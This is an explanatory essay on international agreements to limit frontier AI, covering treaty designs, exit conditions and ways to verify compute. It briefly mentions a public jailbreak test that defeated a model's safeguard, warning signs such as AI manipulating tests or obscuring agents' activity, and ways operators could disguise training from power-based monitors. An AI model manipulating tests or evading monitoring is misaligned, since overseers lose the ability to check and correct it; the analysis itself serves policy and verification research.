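Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Many engineers at American laboratories are foreigners, and so are the people who defend British banks and Japanese power stations. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, so restrictions based on nationality can apply to a company's own staff. They are less effective against a criminal who buys access from a reseller under someone else's name, and they do nothing to stop American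 criminals.

The larger problem is that the ability soon becomes available elsewhere. That same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Tom Uren argued in a Lawfare newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to debate access to Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model. He was right if the aim was to keep such abilities from attackers permanently, but a restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the months before an open-weight equivalent appears to prepare.

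### What defenders can do with the time

The best example so far is Project Glasswing. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and was open to all. Without the head start, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the day Mythos came out. It is hard to say how much harm this prevented, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair.

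Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in 2025 and argued that governments should concentrate on using it, since they can't stop the spread. A few months can make a large difference. Suppose that defenders need two months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, and that most users take another three months to install the fixes. With a gap of seven months, they finish two months before attackers get an equivalent model. With a gap of four months, attackers have a month in which most targets are still vulnerable. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and that the institute warned defenders would have less time to prepare.

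Defenders can also reduce the time they need. Automatic updates would shorten the three months, and AI can write fixes as well as attacks. In biology, the equivalents are screening DNA orders, monitoring sewage for new pathogens, stockpiling protective masks and building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. These measures take years to put in place, so a buffer of a few months helps only if the work began long before.

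Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put such measures at the centre of policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that trying to stop AI from spreading concentrates it in a few hands, and that a society relying on this approach has no other defence when the technology leaks.

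Another advantage of resilience when countries compete is that it doesn't depend on trust. A country that secures its hospitals and power grid is safer whatever its rivals do, and no one has to inspect anything. Resilience also protects against attacks that don't involve AI. The British agency found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, which suggests that a lot of cheap protection is still available. Resilience remains neglected partly because the costs fall on thousands of separate organizations, many of them poor, while much of the benefit goes to others.

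The case for resilience is weaker for an engineered pandemic, because a vaccine that arrives in three months may still come too late for millions of people. Resilience also assumes that careful developers will have a dangerous ability for some time before everyone else does. That delay disappears if the leading developer is itself careless and loses control of a model it never released. Well-defended networks would make it harder for such a model to spread, but only the countries where the developers work can limit what they build.

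## What would an international agreement to limit AI require?

A country can prepare for the AI its rivals build, but short of using force, it can limit their work only by agreement. Such an agreement has to specify what it limits, which states must join, who makes the decisions and how it ends. No government has signed any of the published proposals, which range from a worldwide halt that might last decades to a pact that restricts nothing until a warning sign appears.

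### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty in fifteen articles. Its members would promise not to build ASI or let anyone in their territory build it. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce ASI, they would also give up activities that lead towards it. The treaty sorts training runs by size:

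- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, open its training data to supervised inspection, and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Inspectors can later pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, though the treaty allows exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

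Existing models would stay in use, but nobody could spend more than 10^23 FLOP on training them further.

The treaty also controls chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days so that inspectors could monitor its use. MIRI's *Summary* compares a group of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the ban. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make AI chips.

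An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the definitions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with nuclear inspectors, who check its facilities even though it is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

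They don't expect either government to accept all this at once, so they sketch one possible path. The two countries would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and would begin tracking chips. Then they would set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before bringing the treaty into force. The last stages are to solve the problems that make ASI dangerous and then to build it safely. The early steps require little of either country and would be useful even if the later ones never happened, but each year spent on them makes the final treaty harder to enforce, because training methods keep improving.

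### Where today's models stand

The ban would have stopped nearly every leading model of the past few years. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most of these figures are estimates by Epoch AI or Scher and colleagues.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Multiple of the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring begin | 0.01 |
| 10^24 | The ban begins | 1 |
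| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3 |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, August 2025 | 5 |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10 |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 16 |
| 10^26 | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 100 |
| 5 × 10^26 | xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | 500 |

According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In a separate projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

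MIRI's team set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers build more capable models within any fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as the team assumes, a training run of 10^24 FLOP today achieves about as much as one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP did when DeepSeek-V3 came out. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3.

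Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Earlier GPT models each took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI broke it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Models now also improve by reasoning for longer before they answer, which takes no training compute.

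The proposed remedy is to keep revising the rules. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A government whose developers were profiting from a loophole could therefore keep it open by withholding approval.

Controlling AI training may no longer be enough, and controlling how people use finished models would be harder. In 2025, MIRI's team judged that running existing models did not obviously bring ASI much closer, so controlling training was enough. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also need more invasive controls on what people do with finished models. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that this point is near or already past. The treaty MIRI's team wrote requires inspectors to confirm that chips are not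 doing forbidden research, but the team admits that they don't know how difficult that would be.

### Banning research

The treaty would restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on spreading a training run across many small sites and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. A research division would decide which restricted work to monitor and which to ban, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned work.

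Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but argue that a cap on compute would fail without such restrictions. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, inspectors must watch clusters a third as large each year for the cap to remain as effective. A limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall below two after two years, and to about a fifth of a chip after four, which is within the range of a good home computer. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

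This is also their reply to the objection about surveillance. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, and each country would keep track of them through a national agency, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Watching these specialists is less intrusive than watching everyone's computers. But that comparison holds only if the research ban works. If the forbidden methods leaked, governments would have a reason to watch everyone's computers as well as the specialists.

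A ban on publishing and teaching also raises a constitutional question in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech. An AI research ban would affect far more people and a much larger industry than the nuclear law does, so somebody would surely challenge it in court.

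### The price of a long halt

The treaty's proponents acknowledge its costs. It would give up beneficial AI capabilities and America's technological lead. Inspections might reveal sensitive information, industry and financial markets would lose money, and some of the new powers could help an authoritarian government. The proponents accept these costs because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They want the treaty to be able to last for decades. They think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they doubt it would be long enough to solve alignment.

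Halting AI development could lead to many deaths by delaying medical advances. If more powerful AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, which would justify nearly 14 years of delay. A 30-year halt would have to lower the risk by about 2.2 points to save as many lives as it lost. It would easily do so if the treaty removed most of a 10% risk, but could not if the whole risk were 1%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, and faster medical progress without the halt would weaken it.

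The exceptions for medical AI preserve only some of the benefits that the treaty would give up. They protect systems that read scans or design proteins, but the treaty forbids a general-purpose model that could help with any scientific problem. The treaty's supporters have not shown how much of the benefit narrow systems could deliver.

Data centre owners would also lose some of the value of their chips, since they could no longer use them to train new frontier models. If the American government took control of the chips, the Constitution might require it to pay compensation, though the paper doesn't estimate how much.

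### Who would hold the power?

An organization that can forbid the most valuable technology is dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave control of it to between one and ten people. That is a good reason to prefer control by two governments that can block each other to control by a single company, but it would do little to protect everyone else. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only make suggestions. A member that objected could leave, but it would first have to surrender its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, which for South Korea or Japan would mean giving up a major industry.

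An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate. Every member would have a vote in the agency's general conference. A council of 15, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would take most decisions by majority. The technical limits are the same as in the later version, but other countries could outvote the United States and China together. A request for a medium-sized training run would be approved automatically unless the agency responded or asked for more time within 30 days. In the later version, nothing proceeds until both inspectors sign. The later version's changes probably make the treaty easier for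 the two strongest countries to accept and harder for the others.

Other proposals would allow an international laboratory to do AI development that they forbid everywhere else. Members would pool their researchers and money, and no company or country would need to race. Rendall and colleagues add that collaboration would make it more likely that whoever first deploys ASI knows how to align it. Tolga Bilge's proposal would let national developers use up to 10^23 FLOP to train a model and the joint laboratory up to 2.5 × 10^25, and would ban larger training runs. Training Grok 4 took 20 times the laboratory's maximum, so even the laboratory would be limited to much smaller models than companies already use.

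A joint laboratory run by several governments could become more powerful than any one of them, which gives each a reason not to create it. It would also require more trust than a halt, because governments would have to share their best research. If they trusted each other that much, they could probably agree on a simpler limit.

### Caps, audits and narrower bans

Before MIRI's treaty, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP and a yearly conference in Geneva to review the limits. Countries would also have to hold drills for stopping a dangerous training run. But his text prohibits possessing and using models above the limit as well as training them. Read literally, it would outlaw Claude 3 Opus and almost every leading model since.

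*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes deciding model by model whether development may continue. Government safety institutes would repeatedly audit developers above a compute threshold and would have access to their models' internal workings. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the country would have to stop its development. Private auditors would check the company's security and management, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and they would not exempt an international laboratory.

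Society gives up much less this way than under a general halt, because a model that passes can go ahead. But the plan relies on tests that Scholefield and colleagues call immature. A small change in how a tester words a question can change the result, and Britain's AI Security Institute says that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The remedies discussed in the paper include making developers prove that a model is safe, as operators of nuclear plants must, and running experiments that would be hard to dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon. Auditors would also face great pressure to pass a model that had cost billions, and a country might expect its rival's institute to be lenient. The paper leaves open how the institutes would settle such disputes. Existential Risk Observatory, where two of its authors work, adds that the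 plan does not address mass unemployment or the dangers of a superintelligence that obeys its owner.

A narrower agreement could ban particular uses or abilities. States might promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, or not to build systems that can copy themselves across the internet without human help. States would give up few of AI's benefits under such bans, which could be permanent because they restrict what is dangerous rather than compute. But a determined developer could cheat any existing test for these abilities, and a rule about use would not prevent a loss of control during development.

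A worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement would go further and target the main reason for the recent acceleration, while still allowing companies to sell the models they have. But, as with the ban that Casar wants from Congress, the parties would have to agree on how much help from AI is too much. MIRI's treaty avoids that question, but only by banning human researchers from doing the research too.

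### Agreeing on the brakes

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must do when they appear. She thinks it unrealistic to negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. The signs might include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, a sudden rise in computing power, or methods that make it harder for people to see what AI agents are doing. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, specified steps in development would slow down or stop.

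Under her plan, neither country has to brake while the danger is distant, and the two governments need only agree about catastrophes that neither wants. They also avoid having to start negotiating in the middle of a crisis. The plan's weakness is that some of her warning signs are already visible. If the parties set the levels where AI stands now, they would have to brake on the day they signed, which brings back all the difficulties of a halt. If they set the levels higher, they would need to know how much higher is safe. Each country would also have a reason not to look too closely at its own laboratories, because reporting a warning sign would delay its own work.

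### Starting without the superpowers

A coalition could also begin with middle powers, countries that can't win a race to superintelligence but would suffer from its consequences. In one plan, members would refuse to sell AI hardware to countries outside a system of verified limits, and would restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in fixed steps as an outsider did more dangerous research, up to complete economic isolation. The plan would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

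Middle powers have more leverage than their AI companies alone give them, because the Netherlands makes the essential chip-making machines and South Korea makes most of the advanced memory. But the population condition is hard for them to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce well over 20% of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other very populous countries to join them.

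Leicht objects in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the plan has "no off-ramps" and greatly rewards any member that defects. Washington could offer members private deals one by one, and many of them depend on the United States for defence. The plan's supporters suggest heavy penalties for deserters and hope that fear of extinction will hold the group together. Neither answer is convincing while most of these governments don't yet have that fear.

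The designs differ most in who can block a decision and in what happens at the end:

| Design | What it limits | Who must join | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, chips and research | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The two governments, each with a veto | Both agree that ASI can be safe |
| Superintelligence agency | Training above 10^24 FLOP and chips, among other things | As many states as possible | A council of 15, mostly by majority | The council raises the limits |
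| Miotti | Models above 10^24 FLOP and all human-level AI | Open to every state | A yearly conference, later an agency | The agency has compelling evidence that it can build ASI safely |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models that fail an audit | At least the United States and China | Government safety institutes | Each model may proceed once it passes |
| Joint laboratory | Advanced development anywhere else | Every country with a frontier developer | The laboratory's members | The laboratory builds ASI when it is ready |
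| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI's work on its successors | At least the United States and China | Whoever defines the boundary | It could be permanent |
| Middle powers | Dangerous research outside verified limits | States with 20% of world output and population | The members, by fixed steps | The superpowers join |
| Wagman | Specified steps, after a warning sign | The United States and China | Indicators agreed in advance | Presumably when safeguards catch up |

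### How would the limits end?

Most arms treaties don't plan for a time when their limits are no longer needed, because nobody expects biological weapons, for example, to become safe. Many supporters of a limit on AI, however, hope to build more powerful AI eventually, and every year of waiting delays its benefits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its aim. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

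He imagines raising a compute limit in steps, each of which depends on some condition. A good condition is accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen. It is also verifiable, so that everyone can tell whether it has been met. These two goals usually conflict. A date on the calendar is perfectly clear but has no connection with safety, while "alignment is solved" is the right condition but leaves room for endless argument. Companies that want to resume will also try to satisfy the wording of a condition whether or not the danger has passed. Finke grades the main candidates as follows:

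| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race the moment it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safety under the limits says little about safety without them |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | One state can block it by refusing to join |
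| Enough progress on safety and resilience | High | Medium | Experts disagree about what is enough |

In a safety test that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten questions. The developer then opened the test to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If a treaty had made passing the first test the condition for relaxing its limits, it would have relaxed them even though the model's safeguard could be defeated.

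Existing proposals favour accuracy but don't say clearly what would count as proof. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, would keep a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, along with strong public support. It does not specify how many scientists must agree or who would ask them. MIRI's treaty suggests requiring a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project, but leaves the details open.

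Finke would postpone the problem by applying strict limits for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not then agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. This gives researchers time to learn, but a deadlock would favor a government eager to resume. Extending the limits takes agreement, so that government could reject every proposal and wait for them to expire. In MIRI's treaty, a deadlock leaves the limits in place, which favors the more cautious government. Neither side is likely to sign before it knows whether a deadlock would end the limits or keep them.

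### Leaving early, and the countries outside

A member may also want to leave because a country outside the agreement is catching up. Finke imagines an outsider that obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time the outsider could start training. With the 12 months' notice that MIRI proposes, the member might have to wait another eight months.

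Four months is fairly short notice. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require more. A short notice period also helps a member that wants to race, because the others have less time to respond. His recommendation assumes that members can neither foresee an outsider building frontier AI nor prevent it. If no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

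How much a few holdouts matter depends on how much computing power they can obtain. MIRI argues that the agreement can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Countries would then have a reason to join, since only members could use large numbers of chips. A thousand smuggled H100s running at full speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, but they would need 16 years to match the training run behind Grok 4.

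That protection weakens if algorithms keep improving. If they become three times more efficient each year, then after three years the same thousand chips could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in about seven months. If ASI eventually becomes possible on ordinary hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect, MIRI's treaty could prevent it only through the research ban, which would have to hold in countries that never signed.

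## Could states detect cheating?

Rival states can agree to mutual restraint only if each can tell whether the other is complying. They don't need certainty, and the more a state fears losing control of AI, the less assurance it needs. But verification has to provide that assurance even when the inspected government is trying to cheat.

Most proposals concentrate on chips. Code is easy to copy and ideas travel in people's heads, but a large training run takes a great many machines that only a few factories can make. Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, count new ones as they leave the factory, establish what the known chips are doing, and look for hidden sites. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods into three groups, starting with those that need little or no access to the suspected country. The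 main methods stood as follows in December 2026:

| Task | Method | What it can reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Declarations, then inspectors who count chips and install cameras | How many chips a declared site holds | Ready, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Find chips | Sales and ownership records | Who bought the chips, though often not where they are | In use by researchers |
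| Find chips | Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Proposed; needs chips that resist tampering |
| Count new chips | Tracking from factory to data centre | Where each new chip goes | Proposed, mostly with ordinary inspections |
| Establish use | Limits on data links | Nothing, but they hinder large training runs | Prototype |
| Establish use | Power sensors | Whether a chip is doing the declared work | Tested on single chips |
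| Establish use | Recording traffic and re-running samples | Whether the declared work is genuine | Designs and partial prototypes |
| Establish use | Security features inside chips | A trustworthy log of what ran | Partly built in, but not secure enough |
| Find hidden sites | Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
| Find hidden sites | Electricity records | Smaller sites with a steady load | In use against power theft, proposed for AI |
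| All of these | Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Whatever insiders know | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

### How many chips a forbidden model needs

Nvidia's H100 is rated at almost 10^15 operations per second, but in real training it achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, which is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, would take roughly 29,000 chip-days, such as 290 chips working for 100 days. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that each H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt, and adds about 60% for cooling.

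| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power before cooling | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 3 kW | Less than one eight-chip server |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | About three shipping containers |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | An ordinary commercial building |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | A large data centre |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 145,000 | 145 MW | Nearly twice the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site |

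Some of the newest models may have taken more than Grok 4, but their developers have not published figures.

The table shows why a high threshold is easier to enforce than a low one. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site of that size can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a cheat using a single site too small for satellites to find reliably would need more than nine months to exceed it. If the limit were 10^24, a site one thirty-fifth as large as the 10-megawatt one could exceed it in 100 days.

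Inspectors also have far more sites to check if they include small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

### Finding and counting the chips

The simplest way to find chips is for each government to declare its data centres and let foreign inspectors visit them. The inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments agreed. The largest sites are hard to hide in any case, and Scher and colleagues expect that states could locate large data centres within days or weeks.

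Records can help inspectors judge whether a declaration is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to known smaller owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

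Smuggling makes the Chinese figures especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The sellers' records don't show where these chips ended up, so a government could keep a secret reserve by leaving some of them out of its declaration.

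Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if the owner extracts the key and puts it in another device. Scher and Thiergart consider existing chips too easy to tamper with for this purpose.

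New chips are easier to count than old ones. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, the treaty could require the factory to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this would be enough today, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. But inspectors would also need access to factories in China, where SMIC makes Huawei's chips.

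Tracking new chips gradually reduces the importance of old ones that inspectors missed. If a country hides 5% of the world's computing power when the treaty begins, and the monitored total then grows 2.5-fold a year, the hidden share will be below 1% after two years. But the hidden chips can still train the same forbidden model, so tracking new chips helps more against a rival seeking dominance than against an accident.

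### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one for users (inference). In large-scale training, groups of chips continually exchange updates to the model's weights. Chips used for inference mostly receive questions and send back answers, which take up much less data.

A treaty could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. If that outside link carried 10 megabytes a second, a full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send, but the same link could carry a great many text conversations. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* showed experimentally that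 such limits affect training and inference differently, and in 2026 the engineering firm Amodo Design built a working prototype of a device that imposes them. A great advantage of this method is that inspectors don't need to see any code. However, developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller updates, which makes the limits less effective.

Inspectors can also measure a chip's electric current. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on the permitted activities, answering users and sitting idle, so that anything else would look unusual. He then hid short episodes of AI training among the permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes that he scored, usually within about three seconds, and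 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method depends on an honest reference recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during this recording, the detector may learn to accept training as normal and fail to flag it later. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training they arrange themselves, though these checks can still miss some failures. He also used a model with only 168 million parameters, and his simulated cheats did not adapt to the detector.

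Detectors trained on examples of cheating have a different weakness, which is that they can miss disguises they have not seen. Kimpson reports that a detector from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recognized training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar types of model. Against one unfamiliar disguise, its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%. The researchers then added another test, which brought the rate back up to at least 98%. A government would have more time and money to look for disguises than these researchers did.

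Inspectors can also use measurements of electrical current to set an upper limit on how much computation an operator could have hidden, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) study in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. This limit is much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work, because they then know how much power it should have used.

Re-running samples is also a powerful check by itself. The operator keeps a record of everything its chips did, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that n checks all miss the fraud is (1 − f)^n. When 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. When 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The number of checks depends on the share of the work that is false, not on the size of the data centre, so inspectors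 need to repeat only a tiny part of the work.

### When inspection reveals too much

But an inspector who repeats a company's work may learn how its models are built. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the general problem. An inspected state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it isn't cheating, but what it reveals may also help the rival attack or overtake it. The two can agree only if some level of inspection would catch cheating and still leave the inspected state secure. Often there is no such level, so they don't agree even though both would prefer a limit. The Baruch Plan ran into this problem.

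AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because a rival can copy what its inspectors see. Obtaining a model's weights gives the rival the model itself, which is more than it would gain from learning where a missile silo is. Inspectors might also discover a faster training method, read customers' private messages, or find weaknesses that would help their government sabotage the data centre. AI makes the problem easier in another respect. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its own data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, while keeping the data private.

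*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and other recent designs apply this idea to data centres. A check of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. A device on the data centre's cables records all the traffic to and from groups of chips.
2. The device turns each record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
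3. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching records.
4. A sealed computer re-runs the work and tells the inspectors only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the results match.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (2026) sketches the recording device, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the sealed computer.

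If either side built the equipment, the other would fear that something was hidden in it. According to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides could trust. The newer designs try to avoid the need for such electronics. Both sides would have to trust only simple analog parts that they could inspect, and would cross-check everything else by repeating calculations on several machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds protections such as cutting off outside connections and wiping the chips' memory.

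The system misses cheating if data can get around the recording devices. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that these devices have to intercept all or almost all communication. The system leaks secrets if the sealed computer can send out more than it should. If engineers could limit such a leak to 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, would take about 250 years to get out. But a few pages describing a better training method would take less than two minutes. Confidential checking is therefore much better at protecting a model than at protecting the ideas behind it, and a government that fears losing its best ideas may still refuse it.

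The engineering is at an early stage. *Fides*, which describes an open-source prototype of a recording device, reports that Amodo Design divided the necessary work into 17 parts and graded only four as active. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the sealed computer by proving that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else, but it isn't yet practical at this scale.

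### Looking for hidden sites

None of these devices helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Satellites can find one mainly by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they give off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires tall cooling towers. Few American commercial buildings of about that size have cooling towers, so the site would stand out. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

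Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt limit on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They say that intelligence agencies may do better, but that a state might hide more than 10,000 chips if it deliberately concealed a site.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall imagines that someone in the United States splits a forbidden training run into groups of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. Including cooling, each group uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 households. A group with its own meter would be easy to notice, because most businesses use far less power at night. A more careful cheater would put each group inside a business that already uses at least five times as much power. The United States has about 235,000 such places, and inspectors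 would have to visit some of them at random.

| Secret run, finished in two years (FLOP) | Hidden groups of 16 chips | Visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |
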